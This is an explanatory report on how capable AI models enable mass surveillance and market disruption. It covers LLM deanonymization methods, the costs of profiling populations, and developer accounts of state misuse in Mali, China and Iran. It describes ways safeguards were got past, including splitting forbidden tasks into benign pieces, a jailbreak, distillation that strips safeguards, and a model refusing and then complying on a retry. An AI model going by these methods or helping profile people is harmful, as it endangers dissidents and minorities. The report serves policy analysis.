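# Mass Surveillance and Market Disruption from Highly Capable AI Systems

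## What harms are meant, and how could they follow from AI capabilities?

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Anthropic's commercial AI model Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own machines.

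The same few abilities of advanced AI systems could lead to both mass surveillance and market disruption. These systems can read and link large amounts of personal data, find and exploit flaws in software, and do much office work. A government or company could use them to watch nearly everyone for what it once cost to watch a few people. The same abilities could also move share prices, disrupt payment and trading systems, or eliminate jobs faster than people find new ones. Unlike surveillance, some of these market harms could happen without anyone intending them, so the subject includes more than misuse.

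### Terms

Targeted surveillance collects data about a person whom the police already have a reason to suspect. Mass surveillance collects or analyses data on a whole population, or a large part of it, without a reason to suspect each person. A state that stores everyone's phone records but has enough staff to read only a few hundred can move from targeted to mass surveillance by using software that reads them all, without collecting any new data.

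A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains frontier models and controls access to them. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent can search a network for weak points itself, while a chatbot can explain how to do it.

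Most frontier models are closed, meaning that customers send requests over the internet while the developer keeps the model's files and can watch for misuse and cut customers off. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Open weights have advantages, such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research. But release is permanent, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

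Restricted release, which lies between the two, means that a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations before, or instead of, the public. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model, sending a preview to about 150 organisations from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June the company offered one underlying model in two forms, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass risky queries to a weaker model. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

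Access to Mythos had widened by November. Organisations could apply for it through verification programmes, and enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme could use it inside a product that scans code for flaws, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. "Restricted" therefore means that the developer sets the conditions of access, and many people may still have it.

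In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while attackers look for them to write exploits.

In finance, repricing is a change in asset prices that occurs because investors have changed their view of future earnings or risk. Shareholders can lose money even when a repricing is justified, as when a software company's share price falls because a model really can do what the company's software does.

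### From a capability to a harm

An AI capability causes harm only when someone has a model with that capability and uses it in a way that hurts people. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent 2026 using successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox and harden it. An intelligence agency could use the same capability to find the same bugs, then keep them secret, write exploits and break into Firefox users' computers.

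Test scores measure only what a model can do, so they cannot show how likely a harm is. An agency may have the model but lack the data it needs. A company with both may have no power to arrest anyone. An attack that works in a simulation may fail on a network that staff are monitoring. A capability could lead to misuse by four routes, and a fifth route could lead to market harm without any misuse.

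The developer itself may use its model to cause these harms. It has the most capable version, sometimes months before anyone else, and can switch off the safeguards. Refusals and account bans offer little protection in this case because the developer controls them.

A government may get a developer's help with surveillance by contract or by compulsion. A contract combines the developer's model with things a company normally lacks, such as police records and the legal power to demand more. Compulsion has a recent but partial precedent. In 2026, the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The models returned at the start of July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Limiting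 access to a model is much milder than ordering a company to help spy on people, but the episode shows that a government can override a developer's decision about release.

A customer may break the developer's rules. Anthropic forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, yet its investigators found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for such work, according to the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). One method is to split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. For example, a page that steals passwords looks much like any other login page to the model that writes it. In one Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into small, separate sessions.

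Anthropic detected these cases on its own service and selected them as notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. Apart from one attempt at copying, all the misuse it described ran on models below the strongest class, Fable and Mythos.

Someone may also steal or copy a model. A thief could take the model's files, or a rival could make an imitation by sending the model a huge number of requests and training its own model on the answers. AI researchers call this second technique distillation, and it is legitimate when the owner agrees. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts for more than 151 million such exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in the accusation, but whoever was responsible, distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Limits on a model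 seem to make copying harder. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

In the fifth route, harm comes from many people making the same lawful decision at about the same time. For example, investors might sell a listed company's shares after a demonstration shows that a model can do the work the company sells, and employers who watch the same demonstration might leave junior posts unfilled. Each decision may well be sensible. The harm can begin before the model has replaced anything, because prices and hiring plans depend on what people expect.

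A remedy that works on one of these routes may do nothing on another. Banning an account stops a customer, but not someone running a downloaded copy of the model. A law that binds the intelligence services will not deter a thief. When investors and employers are only reacting to what they see, there is no wrongdoer to stop, and policy can at most slow the change or soften it for the people it hurts.

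### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brought most of these worries together in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asked what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. These people stand for what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

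Amodei argues that sufficiently powerful AI could likely break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of all the electronic communications it found there. A state that broke into every phone without such an AI would still need a vast number of people to read the messages, and an AI without that access could read only what people publish or what companies hand over. Together, he argues, these abilities could produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. Software might also remove a check on autocrats, who today depend on people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse.

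Amodei does not think that surveillance always requires hacking. He writes that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that people have been protected so far because nobody could sort through the recordings.

The essay then asks who might do such things. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI and by undemocratic states that host large data centres. AI companies come next. They have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI-run autocracy would need is illegal for them to build, or at least very suspicious. His example of what they could do is to manipulate their own users, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance,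 designed to protect shareholders, is enough to prevent abuse. (The larger fear behind this part of the essay is that a small group could use AI to seize power.)

Amodei repeats a prediction he first made in 2025, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he agrees that it was probably not displacing jobs when he wrote. His most distinctive argument is that AI could affect many fields at once. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field can normally try another, but that would no longer help if AI displaced junior workers in all of them.

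The forecast is loosely worded. Amodei writes "displace" in one place and "disrupted" in another, and the sentence Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain*, its account of the essay, contains "disrupt". A disrupted job may be changed rather than lost, which makes the prediction hard to check. The economic part of the essay covers jobs and concentrated wealth and does not forecast share prices.

Amodei's company sells the technology whose power he describes, and the ban on chip sales to China that he urges would hold back competitors. The passage on AI companies, which he admits is awkward for him to write, is harder to attribute to self-interest. He also says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

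A more serious objection, raised by the blogger thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is that if an AI can break into any computer and understand everything it finds, surveillance should be rather far down the list of worries, because such a system could do so much else. Thezvi also finds it curious that AI companies rank only fourth, since whoever controlled the most of this AI would have the advantage.

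The objection seems right against the strongest version of Amodei's claim, because a world with an AI that can enter any system has larger problems than wiretapping. But mass surveillance does not require such an AI. The Malian platform drew on the country's own phone networks, and the consultant needed engineering work from Claude. The ranking is harder to defend because it rests on what companies may legally do and on the state machinery they lack, and both could matter less as models improve.

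### What models can do in late 2026

Hacking is the ability with the best official measurements. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately built a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the safeguards, so the tested models were closer to what a developer or someone who stole the model would have than to what a customer can buy.

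In February the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next models beat that trend and came close to the limit of what the institute's tasks could measure.

AI systems have also become better at finding security flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, and Mozilla says the model roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

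Older models are already good enough to read text in bulk. For example, one of the Iranian units in Anthropic's misuse cases analyzed 155,216 tweets. The evidence here on office work comes mostly from Anthropic, which sells the models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest public model as a new standard in coding and finance, and credits it with software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

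It is uncertain how long only a few companies will have such abilities. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, open-weight models that match the hacking skills of December 2026's closed models could become available for anyone to download sometime between April and July 2027. The institute cautions that it cannot tell from its measurement whether open models will match the large jumps that closed ones have made since April 2026.

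## How does AI make it possible to watch a whole population?

### From collecting data to understanding it

Following a suspect used to take a team of officers, and the expense limited how many people the police could watch. Phones and satellite navigation removed most of that expense. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani (2014) and co-author Kevin Bankston calculated that tracking a suspect with a GPS device cost one twenty-eighth as much as assigning officers to follow him. Their estimates ranged from about $275 an hour for watching from a parked van to as little as four cents an hour for tracking the suspect's phone, according to Digital Trends. They argued that high costs had been protecting people's privacy without help from the law, and proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of reasonable expectations of privacy if it cost a tenth as much as the old one or less.

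Collecting data became cheap well before anyone could automate the work of interpreting it. The Intercept (2016) published British documents from 2009 and 2010, leaked by the whistleblower Edward Snowden. In one report, officials warned that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was collecting "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence it already held. In another, they blamed a lack of staff and tools. A programme called PRESTON, which intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people under warrant, picked up more than 5 million communications in six months, and nobody viewed 97% of them. Some of that material was probably worthless, and the documents are old. But the staff could not keep up even though PRESTON covered only people whom the authorities already had a reason to watch.

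In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying. A detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a detective who is spying bugs the person's house and reports what they said. The internet made surveillance automatic because phones and payment cards produce records that a computer can sort, but spying still needed a person to listen to the conversation and make sense of it. China's censors could block posts containing certain words, but that was crude and easy to evade.

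Language models can summarise an hour of talk in a page, sort millions of conversations by topic and answer questions about them. Schneier's examples include who has discussed a subject in the past month, whether somebody told a person to do what he did, and who is planning to attend a protest. Because the conversations are stored, an agency can also ask about the past, including what people said before it took an interest in them. Schneier was making a forecast, and he conceded that the tools of 2023 missed some things and got others wrong. He distinguishes surveillance from spying. The term "mass surveillance" normally covers both, and language models mostly add to the spying.

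Models that can interpret images do something similar for video. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated that using software to process one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, or about $315 per camera. He assumed 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides its input) and an open-weight model that costs 10 cents per million tokens. He expects the price of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring the total to $300 million in two years. That trend may not last, and the estimate leaves out the cost of getting footage from the cameras' owners. Still, a large state could afford $30 billion a year even if prices never fall again.

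### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People often discuss politics, work and their health online under pseudonyms. Identifying the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record is called deanonymization, and researchers were doing it long before language models existed. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four different times is enough to identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on IMDb.

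All three results depended on structured data, meaning tables of dates, places or ratings that an algorithm can compare. A person had to read unstructured text, such as ten years of forum comments, and investigators did that only for valuable targets.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the reading. Their method has four steps:

1. Extract. A language model reads an account's posts and writes a summary of whatever might identify the author, such as jobs, places, interests, writing style and details let slip in passing.
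2. Search. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can then quickly find the closest candidates among thousands or millions.
3. Reason. A cheap model picks the likeliest person from the shortlist, or nobody. A stronger model then compares that one pair in detail.
4. Calibrate. The model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores every match below a chosen threshold.

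The threshold in the last step sets the trade-off between recall and precision. Recall is the share of true matches that the attacker finds, and precision is the share of reported matches that are correct. A high threshold yields fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

Lermen and colleagues tested the method by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct matches because the users had linked to LinkedIn in their forum profiles. The researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the matches, while a version of the Netflix technique adapted to professional details found 0.1%. The search step alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

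Recall fell fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000, and by extrapolation it would be about 45% with a million.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of a Hacker News user, with names and handles removed, and let it search the web without a list of candidates. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a dedicated human investigator might need hours.

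The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities they did not know. Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI and published partly redacted transcripts. The researchers chose the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. They judged that the agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. They had no confirmed identities to check against, so the 9 are probable identifications.

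The Hacker News results are weaker evidence about people who are trying to hide, because everyone in that test had publicly linked their account to a real name and may never have been careful. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and that their measured recall may overstate real-world recall. They expect the measured rate of wrong guesses to be closer to the real-world rate, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people.

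People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were right, they correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two accounts shared only one film, and 48.1% of those whose accounts shared ten or more.

Later work also found that AI can identify people from interviews, but with much less success on a broader set of real ones. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best model configurations identified 47% to 48% of them, and two of the five used open-weight models. But when Wen and Li tested all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, with scientists and other workers, only 43 identifications (3.4%)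 survived repeated checks. They used a smaller model for most of that work, so a stronger one might do better. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48% to the risk for an ordinary interviewee.

Identification rates also varied by occupation. Counting only confident answers on the synthetic interviews, the models identified on average 51% of professors, whose publications and employers are easy to look up, and 6% of actors. Removing names offers little protection to people who are identifiable. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names in a sample of transcripts whose interviewees at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of them.

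AI agents can also identify some people in old data that was released as anonymous. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix problem, giving agents two ratings, with errors added, to match against 1,000 anonymous users. GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the hand-built method. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, so language models are not always better. The paper also tested 40 search histories from logs that AOL released in 2006, chosen for their repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access put names to 10 of them. The people who judged those logs safe in 2006 could not test them against today's tools, and anything released as anonymous now faces the same risk from future tools.

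AI can also identify people by their writing style, even when they disclose no facts about themselves. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her after she pasted in 125 words from an unpublished draft. The model also recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports the same result for one of its writers with a passage from his 2019 book, though this is a weaker test because the book may have been in the model's training data. The model did not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, and Mills's *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* objects that the danger so far is to well-known writers.

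That seems right for now, but even the model's mistakes can reveal someone's social circle. When Piper gave it a friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper herself. That might be enough to give police a place to start, and it could put the wrong person under suspicion.

### Inferring what people have not said

A government that knows who someone is may also want to know what they think. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort Americans into Republicans and Democrats by their posts on Reddit and a debating site. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall; guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. Using only posts in categories other than politics, GPT-4o scored about 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site.

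A user's comments in a single Reddit community gave a score of only about 0.61. Much of the gain came from combining the communities where the model was most confident. Discussions of religion and economics were more revealing than those of sport or music, and even nonpolitical words such as "Tesla" carried a political signal.

These people were easier to classify than the average person. The Reddit users had won approval in openly partisan communities, the debaters had declared a party, and the model had only two parties to choose from. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models are now much more capable.

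Photographs can reveal where people have been. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location. Their method has a model list visual clues, such as vegetation and building styles, and then narrow the location from region to street. With Gemini 3 Flash, it placed 25.7% of the pictures within one kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents each. Broad features of a scene were usually enough to identify the region, while small local details identified the street. When the researchers altered a few of those details before the model saw the picture, the share placed within one kilometre fell to 3.8%, which suggests a defence. But few people will edit their holiday photographs that way, and nobody can edit pictures that others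 have taken of them.

### What it costs to profile a million people

At $1 to $4 per attempt, running the Hacker News agent on a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million. Lermen and colleagues say only that the same work could take a human hours. If we assume five hours per person at $50 an hour, including overheads, the human version would cost $250 million and take about 2,800 analysts a year. The agent would then be about 60 to 250 times cheaper, far more than the tenfold drop in cost that Soltani and Bankston thought should worry a court.

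The time saved may matter even more. Wen and Li's five best configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. A thousand copies working in parallel could therefore process interviews with a million people in between half a day and three days, which is too little time for an agency to recruit 2,800 analysts.

These sums cover all attempts, most of which would fail. If the agent identified only 3.4% of the million people, as it did with the real interviews, it would produce 34,000 names at roughly $30 to $120 each. That is still cheap, and human analysts would also fail to identify most people on the list.

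A state often doesn't need to deanonymize anyone, because it already has messages with names attached, which it has intercepted, demanded from a phone company or bought. It then only has to read them. If a person sends and receives 5,000 words a day, which is a high estimate, that makes about 2.4 million tokens a year. At Dwarkesh's price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about 25 cents. Reading the messages of ten million people would cost about $2.4 million a year, plus the cost of generating the model's notes. Even if the real price were several times higher, money would no longer limit how many people's messages a government could read.

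### False alarms

Cheap analysis can still be wrong, and even a small error rate produces many wrong answers across a whole population. Suppose software scans everyone's messages in a country of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. With a recall of 90%, it correctly flags 900 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are planning violence.

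The system sounds accurate because 90% and 1% describe how it treats each group separately. The list is poor because one group is 10,000 times larger than the other. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for their own version of the problem, in which some of the people an attacker looks up have no match to find:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of people with a match for whom the attacker picks the wrong one, and F is the false-alarm rate among everyone else. Substituting π = 0.0001, R = 0.9, W = 0 and F = 0.01 gives the 0.9% precision in the example.

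An agency can get a far more usable list by raising its threshold and accepting lower recall. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. In the example, the list would then contain 90 real targets and 10 innocent people.

That estimate is uncertain, though. When matches are so rare, 90% precision requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, but the test included only 5,000 profiles without a match. A test that small could easily produce no false alarms even if the true rate were one in 10,000. At that rate, the list would hold the same 90 real targets and about 1,000 innocent people, so its precision would be 8%.

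Testing the flagged people a second time also helps. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 810 real targets and about 1,000 innocent people. But such mistakes are rarely independent, so the improvement is usually smaller. A novelist researching a bomb plot will look suspicious to both models for the same reasons. Human investigators could do better, but at five hours a case, the original list of 100,000 would occupy about 280 of them for a year. An agency that wants accurate results would still run short of analysts, much as MI5 did.

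When a government is looking for something common, a much smaller share of the people it flags are false matches. Suppose that 4 million of the 10 million people support the opposition, and that software recognises 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of everyone else. It would list 3.2 million real supporters and 1.2 million others, a precision of 73%, even though it is far less accurate than the tool in the first example. A large political minority is therefore easier to find than rare plotters, and a repressive state may care more about the minority.

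Whether errors restrain a government depends on who bears the consequences. Where police need a judge's approval to search a house and prosecutors need evidence to convict, each false flag wastes the state's time and may embarrass it in court. Where a state can refuse someone a passport, a job or a train ticket on suspicion alone, nearly all the harm falls on the person flagged. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which checks people for supposed signs of instability and has reportedly led to interventions based on uncertain, probabilistic results. Democracies have scored whole populations too. The paper also cites SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that used the communications metadata of 55 million people to estimate who might have links to terrorism. At that scale, a 1% false-alarm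 rate would wrongly flag about 550,000 people.

Errors are a problem even for a ruthless government. Detaining 100,000 people is harder than listing them, and a list that is 99% wrong is little help in stopping a plot. But if the government wants to keep people away from a demonstration, it may not much mind whom it flags, because a false accusation still frightens the accused and their neighbours. Software also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the decision. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) lists obscured accountability, greater reach and lower cost among the ways AI can worsen authoritarian rule. An official who acts on a wrong score can blame the software, and without a court or a free press the accused has little chance of finding out what the score was.

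## How have governments used commercial AI models for surveillance?

AI developers are the main source of evidence on how governments use AI for surveillance, because they can see what their customers ask for. Anthropic published the fullest account in September 2026, covering surveillance operations that it shut down between January and July. Most were linked to state bodies in Mali, China and Iran. Some operators used Claude to write software that collects information about people. Others used it to analyze and report on information they had already collected. Those doing analysis needed Claude every day, but operators could run the finished software without it.

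### Claude as engineer: Mali

The Malian platform, Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and voice calls. According to Anthropic, it can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. Claude did the consultant's engineering but did not analyse the intercepted material. A different model writes the dossiers.

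Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The software originally required a warrant before it would write a dossier on a phone number. The consultant removed that requirement, leaving the check off by default, so an officer needs only a phone number to get a dossier. The consultant also let the system keep its data indefinitely. A warrant check is a weak safeguard because an officer could enter a false order number, but the officer would have to lie, and the entry may leave a record that a judge or a later government could find.

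Mali has few other safeguards. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Mali 2025 GDI Scorecard* (2026) gives the country 0 out of 100 for oversight of its intelligence services. EU SEE (2025), which monitors conditions for civil society, reports that the journalist Alfousseini Togo was arrested and sentenced over an article criticising the Ministry of Justice, and that Yeri Bocoum, who had covered a banned demonstration, was abducted and detained. Both cases predate Anthropic's discovery, and nothing connects them to Lakana 360. But a service that can look up everyone a journalist has phoned could be used to find both the journalist and their sources.

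### Claude as analyst: China

The Chinese users mostly used AI models to read material and prepare documents. One group of accounts compiled dossiers on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The dossiers followed templates with a place for scandals and other information that might give the state leverage. Anthropic reports that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts.

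Even 2,000 investigations a month would be about 100 every working day, more than a small staff could check against the sources. The office has presumably accepted more mistakes to complete more investigations, and the people described in the dossiers are unlikely ever to read them.

Three more accounts worked on what the Chinese authorities call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or closely watching their movements and messages. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for the route of a pro-democracy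 march in Vancouver. The bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for this work, which suggests that it wanted more officers to adopt the practice.

Most of this surveillance is targeted. In another Chinese operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a government contractor, Claude processed 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, a volume that a single clerk could read. Claude saved the operators the work of sorting the articles by political sensitivity and rewriting them as official briefings.

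The most intrusive Chinese operation targeted Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, who were living in Syria. The operator had extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to profile people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. The operator was particularly interested in those with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could pressure.

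The same operator then spent several days trying to recruit informants who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, offering to pay them. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. This let one person do what had previously required a linguist and probably a case officer. Anthropic attributes the operation, with low confidence, to a contractor for Chinese state security.

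### Claude as both: Iran and a commercial vendor

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units, which it ties with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in the city of Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

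Both units fed data into the same case-management system. Each person's file holds a national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action". The unit itself reported the figure of 6,388, and Claude did not necessarily work on every profile. The figure is also small for a country of roughly 90 million people, at about 25 people per working day. A separate Iranian account came closer to mass surveillance. Its owner had Claude design parts of a platform that combines number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers and could record anyone who passes a checkpoint.

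Governments can also buy such systems. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user was building a platform, probably for customers in the Gulf, that mapped where social media users lived and sorted them into urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural groups. It labelled people as supporters or opponents of the government, and Claude attached a confidence rating to each judgement. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had used the later stages against real people.

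### Where the model refused

Claude tended to refuse when the wording of a request made its purpose clear. In the Syrian operation, it refused to help with covert interrogation or to create large numbers of fake personas. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. In the "stability maintenance" cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report but complied on a later attempt, which gave the student the list of ten citizens. Claude did not refuse another user in that group over many sessions.

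A list of named citizens to be intercepted or interrogated is unambiguous, and Claude had already identified the problem once. Better training could make a model refuse such a list every time. But a piece of surveillance software can look harmless, so to detect a surveillance system under construction, a developer probably has to examine everything an account does over weeks. That means monitoring customers more closely, including the great majority who are doing nothing wrong.

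### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published similar cases since February 2025. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. Their sales material claimed that Chinese embassies and intelligence agents abroad had received the results. This was the first such effort the company had caught, according to Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code*. The tool did not run on ChatGPT. Its code most often named a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

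Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described a user who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people travelled. The user asked only for the proposal, and OpenAI could not establish whether the system existed. Other users tried to find out who was funding a critic's X account, or who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them public information that did not answer these questions.

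ChatGPT did not always refuse surveillance requests outright. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request for a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. How much this partial refusal hindered the user depends on whether they already knew how to collect the posts.

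In OpenAI's cases from 2025, users typically wanted designs and sales pitches, and OpenAI thought they were individuals rather than institutions adopting ChatGPT on a large scale. Anthropic's cases from 2026 include finished products and daily routines. Governments may well have moved from planning surveillance tools to using them in that time, especially as models became better at writing software. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two companies have different products and customers, and each chose which cases to publish.

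### What account bans achieve

Banning an account from an AI model works best before the surveillance software is finished. The S2T account lost access to Claude before its platform was ready, though the vendor could continue with another model. In Mali, the ban came too late because the intelligence service already had the software and could run it with local models.

Refusals can be just as easy to get around. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

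The user's other reports described AI systems for monitoring and profiling people that ran mainly on locally installed open-weight models. The reports mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm these descriptions, but they are consistent with what Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios. He said some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble.

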